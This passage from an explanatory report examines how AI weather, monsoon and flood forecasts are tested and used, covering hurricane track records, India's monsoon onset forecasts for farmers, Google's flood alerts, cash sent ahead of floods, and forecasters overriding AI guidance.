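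### Forecasts made directly from observations

ECMWF's real-time trial of AI-DOP, the prototype that forecasts from observations without an analysis, began to make AI forecasting less dependent on physics-based systems. In November 2026, ECMWF described connecting the model to the software that collects and checks observations for the IFS. That software runs in ten-minute cycles, so AI-DOP can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations and could in principle update every hour or half hour.

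Two versions of AI-DOP run every day, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km. They use only part of the available data, including satellite soundings, winds over the sea, and observations from weather stations, ships, aircraft and balloons. AI-DOP was trained on observations placed on a grid and, unlike AIFS, not on ERA5.

AI-DOP's speed could compensate for some loss of accuracy. If it starts from data six hours newer than a conventional forecast available at the same time, its forecast for tomorrow afternoon has a lead time six hours shorter. Even if AI-DOP were only as accurate at each lead time as the conventional system is six hours further ahead, the two forecasts for that afternoon would be equally good.

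ECMWF says the trial showed that such forecasts can capture significant weather events. However, miss rates and false-alarm rates cannot be calculated from a few captured events alone.

AI-DOP could one day provide the backup a city needs when data assimilation fails. It would not be completely independent, because the same software supplies observations to AI-DOP and the IFS, and a fault in that software could stop both.

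### Blends of AI and physics-based forecasts

If two forecasts make different errors, their average is often better than either. Let the better forecast have a typical error of 1 and the other an error of $k$, with a correlation of $r$ between them. If neither is biased, the mean squared error of the average is

$$\frac{1 + k^2 + 2rk}{4}$$

Averaging two equally good forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduces the typical error by about 11%. At the same correlation, if one forecast's typical error is more than about 23% larger than the other's, the average is less accurate than the better forecast alone.

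In the Atlantic in 2025, the track error of ECMWF's physics-based model three days ahead was 54% larger than DeepMind's, so a simple average of the two forecasts would probably have been worse than DeepMind's alone. Five days ahead, the errors were almost equal, and an average would probably have helped. This is a rough guide because the correlation of 0.6 is an assumption.

HCCA, NHC's weighted blend of models, gives more weight to models that have done well in the past and corrects their known biases. In 2025, its average error three days ahead was 162 km, worse than DeepMind's 123 km, but five days ahead it had the smallest error of all, 301 km against 321 km. NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its blends only in 2026, so the 2025 figures do not measure the benefit of including it.

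NOAA's HGEFS is a more direct test of mixing the two methods. In initial testing, it consistently did better than either the AI ensemble or the physics-based ensemble alone, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). This is NOAA's own claim from before the launch, and NOAA gave no figure for the gain.

Published versions of NOAA's announcement also differ on how good the AI ensemble is alone. According to the insideHPC version, it has 18 to 24 hours more skill than GEFS, but according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, its skill is comparable. If the AI ensemble does have that much more skill, adding the physics-based members would improve the blend only if they corrected errors the AI ensemble makes often.

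NOAA made the 31 AI members by further training GraphCast on NOAA analyses and saving the network at different points. Because all 31 come from one network, they may all miss the same outcomes, as the FourCastNet ensemble missed Hurricane Lee's strength. Physics-based members could add outcomes that none of the AI members can produce.

### Too few storms and too many versions

The number of forecasts in the hurricane tables overstates the size of the record. NHC issues a forecast every six hours, so the 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic cover at most 15 days of start times. They come from no more than 11 storms, and successive forecasts for one storm share much of the same error. DeepMind's lead at one to three days is unlikely to be pure chance, because it appears against both physics-based models and official forecasts. The five-day differences in the Atlantic are too small to support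 a ranking.

The record provides even less evidence about the worst storms. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest number in any season. A model that correctly forecast all three could still have a true miss rate of up to 63%, at the 95% confidence level used in the city's contract.

Frequent upgrades shorten the record further. The first version of AIFS Single ran for five months and version 1.1 for nine. The first AIFS ENS ran for ten months and the first AIGFS for seven, so none of the four ran for a full year. Two versions of AIFS Single each covered part of the summer of 2025, and a third covered the summer of 2026.

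For the city with about six dangerously hot days a summer, the current version could therefore have a perfect record in 2026 and still have a true miss rate of up to 39%. The city could ask for forecasts of past summers from that version. Moldovan and colleagues report that a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one chip, so forecasts for 900 summer days would take less than two days. Only the summer of 2025 could be added to the record, though, because ECMWF trained the second version of AIFS ENS on data up to 2024. With no misses on the 12 hot days of both summers, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%.

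## Evidence from forecasters and decision-makers

Even a model with a long, accurate record of live forecasts is useful only if someone makes a better decision because of it. A more accurate forecast may not change a decision, or it may arrive after a farmer has already sown.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose the owner of a riverside warehouse can pay 20,000 to protect her stock from a flood that would otherwise cause 200,000 of avoidable damage. Doing nothing costs her $pL$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of a flood and $L$ the avoidable loss, so she should pay the cost of protection, $C$, when

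$$p > \frac{C}{L} = \frac{20{,}000}{200{,}000} = 10\%$$

If the true probability is 12% but the forecast gives 8%, she leaves the stock unprotected, which saves her 20,000 but gives her an expected loss of 24,000. The same error of four percentage points would cost her nothing if the true probability were 34% and the forecast gave 30%, because she would protect the stock either way. Greater accuracy helps her only when it moves a forecast to the correct side of 10%.

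Thresholds differ between users, so two users can rightly prefer different models. Suppose two models issue yes-or-no warnings over the same 1,000 days, during which there are 50 floods. Model A issues warnings on 120 days and correctly warns of 45 floods, while model B issues warnings on 50 days and correctly warns of 35. A factory owner faces the same avoidable loss of 200,000 but has to stop production to protect the site, which costs 80,000 each time.

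| Total cost over 1,000 days | Warehouse (20,000 per warning) | Factory (80,000 per warning) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow model A | 3.4 million | 10.6 million |
| Follow model B | 4.0 million | 7.0 million |
| Never protect | 10 million | 10 million |

The warehouse owner should choose model A. The factory owner should choose model B, and would lose less by ignoring all warnings than by following model A. Real models differ in the same way, as the counts of missed heat records and false alarms for HRES and Aurora showed.

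A calibrated probability forecast could serve both owners, because each could apply their own threshold. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) make this argument for farmers in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, because a forecaster cannot observe each farmer's land, savings and other income. A 30% chance that the first rains will not last may be too risky for a family that lives off one crop, but acceptable to one with a second income.

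The cost-loss rule minimises average cost, which is not everyone's aim. A farmer whom one failed harvest would ruin may sensibly pay for protection against a 5% risk, even if this costs more on average. Aitken and colleagues show that an accurate forecast can make such a farmer better off while lowering expected profit, for example by prompting a switch to drought-tolerant seed with a smaller yield. They therefore propose judging a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions rather than by one season's profits, which can mislead. But farmers who believed a wrong forecast would also change their decisions, so this test works only if someone has separately checked the forecast's calibration.

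### A benchmark built on the sowing decision

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when continuous monsoon rain would begin in their area. Earlier public forecasts gave farmers little help in deciding when to sow. The national forecast, issued weeks ahead, gave the date the monsoon would reach Kerala, at the southern tip of India, which has little correlation with when the rains start elsewhere. Forecasts of the monsoon's local progress covered only the next one to three days.

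Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, designed the test that guided the choice of models. They defined monsoon onset as the start of the first five-day wet spell with at least the typical rainfall for such a spell at that location, and ignored any spell before the monsoon's usual arrival in Kerala. They compared six AI models and the physics-based IFS with rain gauge data. They measured the average error in days and also counted misses and false alarms, because a farmer who sows on a false onset can lose the crop.

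Masiwal and colleagues started forecasts twice a week from the beginning of May, as a live service would. They did this to expose false alarms, which tests of single events tend to leave out. They also ran the open models for 1965 to 1978, because the 2019 to 2024 test period contained only six onsets at each place. The starting data for the earlier years are less accurate, but those years predate the models' training data.

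In central India, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead had errors about two days smaller than those from using the historical average date. At 16 to 30 days, most models did about as well as the historical average or worse. The sample was too small to rank the models reliably, and none was best on every measure, so practical limits counted heavily in the choice of model.

| Model | Decision | Main reason |
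|---|---|---|
| AIFS, NeuralGCM | Used | Skilful enough and quick to run and test |
| GraphCast | Rejected | Too little skill several weeks ahead |
| FuXi | Rejected | Forecast no onset at all in some summers |
| FuXi-S2S | Rejected | The team could not run it quickly from live data |
| GenCast | Rejected | Needed about 100 times as much computing, so testing it on many past years was too slow |

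In some cases FuXi never produced a signal for farmers to sow, but it was competitive on other measures, so someone comparing only average errors might have chosen it. GenCast was among the most skilful models but needed too much computation to test thoroughly.

The benchmark does not show that AI models are better than physics-based ones at this task. The physics-based IFS was one of two models that kept some skill to about three weeks on all three non-probabilistic measures. Precision Development, which worked on the messages, claims in *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* that the chosen AI models clearly outperformed other available forecasts. That may be true of the forecasts farmers could already get, but the benchmark does not show that the AI models clearly outperformed the IFS.

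### Forecasts that improve on what farmers know

A farmer who has seen no continuous rain by 26 June knows that the onset is still to come. For an area around 18°N, past onset dates give a 9% chance of onset in the following week. Aitken and colleagues removed the dates that had already passed and rescaled the rest, which raised the chance to 42%. A farmer who prepares the field only when the chance exceeds 30% would wait if given the first estimate but start preparing if given the second.

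This updated estimate is much harder to beat than a fixed average date. More than a week ahead, the AI models alone did not beat it by enough to meet the researchers' standard for sending forecasts to farmers. NeuralGCM's probabilities were also overconfident. The team therefore combined rainfall forecasts from AIFS and NeuralGCM with the updated historical probabilities in a statistical model that could weight each source differently at each lead time.

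In tests on data from 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than the updated baseline's. The gain shrank at longer lead times but persisted up to four weeks ahead. These years overlap with the AI models' training data, which could have inflated the result. In tests on data from 1965 to 1978, the gains were smaller and persisted up to three weeks ahead.

The 2025 monsoon was a good live test because it behaved unusually. It reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled from 29 May for more than two weeks. AIFS and NeuralGCM runs started on 20 May predicted both the early rain in the south and then the long dry period over much of central India. The blend's Brier score for the season was about 20% better than that of the fixed historical dates. Aitken and colleagues point out that the blend was about as accurate as in a typical year, and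 that the gain looked large because the historical dates were a poor guide in 2025.

The forecast messages did not always reach farmers in time. The programme covered 28 grid cells, each 2° (roughly 200 km) across. In seven of them, the rains began, by the agricultural definition, before any forecast went out. In five others, one forecast went out one to three days after the onset. The researchers excluded these late forecasts from the scores, which is reasonable for judging the model, but even a skilful model could not help farmers in the first seven cells decide when to sow.

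### How farmers responded

After the 2025 forecasts, government call centres phoned farmers in two of the 13 states, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Between 31% and 52% said they had changed their planting decisions, mainly how they prepared the land and when they sowed, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. India's Press Information Bureau gives the same range beside the total for all 13 states, so readers could mistake it for a national result.

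Farmers reported these figures themselves, and there was no comparison group. Farmers adjust their plans every year as they watch the weather. If 25% would have changed their plans anyway, the forecasts changed the decisions of only 6% to 27%. Approval is even weaker evidence, because a farmer can find a forecast useful and still sow on the same day as before. In an earlier programme that reached 9.45 million farmers, 90% of those surveyed by phone found the forecasts useful for planting decisions, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*.

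The best evidence that monsoon forecasts change decisions comes from a randomised trial of a different forecast. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (*The value of forecasts*, 2024) assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to receive a forecast, insurance or neither. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research produced the forecast, which farmers received at least a month before the monsoon season.

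Burlig and colleagues found that a forecast of an average monsoon led farmers who had too optimistically expected early rain to cultivate 22% less land and spend 30% less on fertiliser. It led those who had expected late rain to cultivate 15% more land and spend over a third more on investments such as seed and labour. Insurance, by contrast, led the optimistic farmers to invest more.

The optimists' farm profits fell, but they halved their debts and their profits from other businesses rose by 47%, so the researchers concluded that the forecast probably made them better off. An evaluation based only on farm profits would have counted the forecast as a failure. Among the pessimists, production rose by 22% but average profits hardly changed. The trial shows that farmers respond strongly to a forecast they trust, so a wrong forecast can also do them more harm if they trust it. The trial does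 not measure the effect of the 2025 AI forecasts, which had different lead times and arrived as text messages.

Michael Kremer, an economist who co-directs the University of Chicago initiative behind the monsoon forecasts, says such programmes probably generate more than $100 for farmers for every dollar the government spends. *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025) reports this estimate alongside criticism from Arun Shanker, an Indian plant physiologist, who wants the messages to include soil moisture, heat stress and the crop's needs at each stage. The phone surveys covered decisions, so they cannot confirm the return Kremer expects.

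The India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-enabled onset forecasts in May 2026. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reports that they cover 3,196 administrative blocks, with weekly updates up to four weeks ahead and an error of four days. If that figure is a standard deviation and errors are normally distributed, onset would fall more than a week from the predicted date in about 8% of blocks, or roughly 250. Farmers need to know that risk as well as the most likely date.

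Monsoon forecasts can have large errors. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that the department expected the monsoon to reach Kerala on 26 May 2026, but it arrived on 4 June. The Kerala forecast was separate from the new block forecasts, so this error does not measure their accuracy.

### River gauges and flood warnings

Google's AI flood model uses weather data and past river flow to predict how much water a river will carry. It issues forecasts for river basins in over 80 countries, and Google's researchers consider it about as good as the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Union's forecasting service, according to the news site The Xylom.

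Researchers often score such models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1-\frac{\sum_t (q_t-\hat{q}_t)^2}{\sum_t (q_t-\bar{q})^2}$$

Here $q_t$ is the measured flow on day $t$, $\hat{q}_t$ the predicted flow and $\bar{q}$ the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average flow every day scores 0. *AIFL* (2026) describes another AI river model and compares it with Google's at 1,218 gauges for 2021 to 2024. Google's model had a median NSE of 0.624, against 0.518 for AIFL. At the median gauge, the squared error of Google's model was therefore 38% of the squared error from predicting the average flow every day.

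A good NSE does not guarantee good flood warnings. It includes every day of the year, and on a river that rises each monsoon, a model can score well just by following the seasons. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) gives separate results for floods. It tests an AI model at 480 gauges, each of which the researchers had left out of the training data for the version they tested there. The median Kling–Gupta efficiency, a score that combines correlation, bias and variability, was 0.595 out of a possible 1. For flood events, the researchers used the F1 score:

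$$F_1 = \frac{2H}{2H+M+F}$$

$H$ is the number of floods the model caught, $M$ the number it missed and $F$ the number of false alarms. The average score was 0.20 across floods expected anywhere from every year or two to once in 500 years. A model that caught two floods out of ten and raised eight false alarms would score 0.20. This result does not apply directly to Google's model, but it shows how much flood detection can differ from accuracy over all days. Many flood-prone villages have no river gauge nearby, so tests at gauges left out of training are more relevant to them.

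VentureBeat's *Google expands AI-powered flood alerts to all of India* reports Google's claim that its notifications reached 30 million people in flood-affected areas. But phone alerts miss many of the people at risk. In a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in Bihar, only about one in five respondents used a smartphone, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*.

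Trained volunteers can pass warnings on to people without smartphones. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* describes a randomised trial in 319 Bihar communities that combines Google's alerts with paid incentives for volunteers. Initial results show that people in communities with the programme were 28% more likely to receive a flood warning. This leaves open whether people who receive a warning then move livestock, protect food or leave in time.

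Suppose a model catches 80% of floods, 50% of households receive the warning, and 60% of those act on it. If these chances are independent, a household facing a flood would act on a warning 24% of the time. Catching 90% of floods would raise this to 27%, while increasing the share of households that receive warnings from 50% to 64% would raise it to about 31%. With these invented figures, the improvement in delivery would help more than the improvement in the model.

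The Indian Red Cross's *Improving Flood early warning alert system* reports that community members and volunteers confirmed the accuracy of every alert issued, over 90 in Bihar and more than 40 in Assam. The record covers only issued alerts, so it cannot be used to count floods that came without one.

### Cash before the flood

Some aid organisations use flood forecasts to decide when to send people money. In 2024, GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts in Kogi State, Nigeria, and set the trigger for payments at a predicted flood covering 20% of a community's area. Its staff also checked the forecasts against local reports of water levels. The charity enrolled 38,000 people in advance and paid 3,250 of them early, although The Xylom puts the number paid early at 4,463.

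Preparation mattered as much as the forecast. In its 2022 pilot in Nigeria, GiveDirectly had enrolled too few people and could make payments only after major flooding. According to *4 things GiveDirectly got right and wrong*, the money reached survivors weeks after the flood, too late to help them prepare even if the forecast had been perfect.

For its work in Bangladesh, GiveDirectly set a higher trigger, a predicted flood over more than half of a village. This avoids more payments to villages that stay dry but misses more villages that flood. The cost-loss rule suggests a fairly low trigger for cash, because poor households benefit from the money even if no flood comes, whereas an unnecessary evacuation is mostly a loss. With a fixed budget, though, money that goes to a dry village is not available for a flooded one. NetHope's case study *AI Supported Triggers for Cash Transfers, GiveDirectly*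 (2025) emphasises local knowledge and continuous recalibration of the forecasts.

Evaluations of early payments are encouraging. *The importance of being early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) studied payments made in Bangladesh five days before a flood peak. Households that received the money were better off during the flood and three months later, and they lost fewer assets. The International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) reports a randomised comparison of cash given before and after a flood in northeast Nigeria. Households paid beforehand took more precautions and invested more in productive assets. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) found gains in food security and well-being in Bangladesh and Nepal when cash arrived within days of a flood instead of months later.

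These evaluations measure the benefit of early cash, so they support AI-triggered aid only indirectly. The payments Pople and colleagues studied relied on hydrological modelling. The Star's *Armed with AI and cash, Nigerian farmers act before floods* (2024) reports that the Nigerian evaluation used GloFAS and data from national agencies, and that the International Rescue Committee planned to use Google's forecasts only afterwards. The Xylom describes plans for a randomised trial in Bangladesh in 2026 with more than 100,000 families, which could directly test payments triggered by Google's forecasts.

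Showing that an AI trigger is better than an older one would be harder. If the two triggers led to the same payments in 90% of villages, the average difference between them across all villages would be at most a tenth of the effect of early cash. A trial would need about 100 times as many villages to detect that difference as to detect the effect of early cash.

### When forecasters should override AI guidance

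Forecasters decide how much weight to give an AI model before a warning reaches the public. McGovern and colleagues argue that forecasters' trust depends on their experience with the model over time, its documented performance in a range of extreme events, and whether it meets their needs. They have also interviewed users about methods that explain what an AI model has learned. Such explanations may increase trust, but a convincing one could lead a forecaster to accept a wrong forecast.

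NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed lets forecasters and emergency managers try new tools during severe weather and give developers feedback. McGovern's team planned to develop an AI system there that predicts where storms are most likely in the next 30 minutes. The team also reports that another AI system significantly improved short-term hail prediction. That result measures the tool's accuracy, but a forecaster under time pressure could still misread or ignore its predictions.

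Suppose an AI model gives correct yes-or-no guidance in 80 cases out of 100, and a forecaster overrides it in 16. If half of those overrides correct an error and half replace a correct forecast, the total stays at 80. If 12 overrides correct errors and four introduce them, the total rises to 88. The forecaster follows the model equally often in both situations, so a survey of trust could not distinguish between them. A testbed could, by giving forecasters the same past cases with and without the AI guidance.

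In a rough real-world example from 2025, the US National Hurricane Center's official three-day forecasts were worse than Google DeepMind's for Atlantic hurricane tracks but better for eastern Pacific hurricane intensity. Forecasters may therefore have given the AI model too little weight for tracks while improving on it for intensity. It was their first season with the model, so some caution was reasonable.

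The Met Office says that operational meteorologists will remain an integral part of forecasts and warnings, using their expertise "where it counts". Kirstine Dale, its chief AI officer, told Tech Monitor that people still have to validate results and interpret unprecedented events. Ramsdale (2026) also argues in *Beyond the forecast* that human expertise still matters in the age of AI.

Dale's argument is plausible because a meteorologist can reason from observations and physics when an AI model has no similar storm in its training data. But forecasters have no experience of unprecedented weather either, so their judgement may also fail. These accounts describe the role the Met Office wants people to have, but do not measure how often its forecasters improve an AI forecast.

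Government Transformation's *Case study* describes a Met Office trial that measured accuracy as well as speed. The prototype took under five minutes to do a task that takes an expert meteorologist between a few hours and a day, but its accuracy was only 52% to 62%. An expert would still have to find and correct many errors, which would use up some of the time saved.

### Public confidence in AI forecasts

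A Met Office survey published in 2026 found that about 80% of people would be confident making weather-related decisions with physics-based forecasts, but only about 40% with AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45% for AI. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that around a fifth did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be. AI models were not yet a routine part of Met Office forecasts, so most respondents were judging a product they had not knowingly used. Edward Pope, the study's lead author, calls their doubt "rational scepticism".

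The Met Office also surveyed people after its red warning for extreme heat in June 2026. In the affected area, 96% had known about the warning, and 97% of those said they had acted on it, or about 93% of everyone surveyed there. Asking what people did gives more direct evidence about decisions than asking about their confidence, but the answers are still self-reported. Drinking more water and moving an elderly relative to a cool room could both count as action, although they offer very different protection.

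Confidence in AI forecasts could grow quickly with use. Suppose someone initially estimates that a model is 40% accurate and gives that estimate as much weight as ten past forecasts, four of them correct. If 45 of the next 50 forecasts are correct, the estimate rises to 49 out of 60, or 82%. Nearly all of those 50 forecasts would be for ordinary weather, but the person might rely on the model just as much in a record heatwave, when its accuracy could be much lower.
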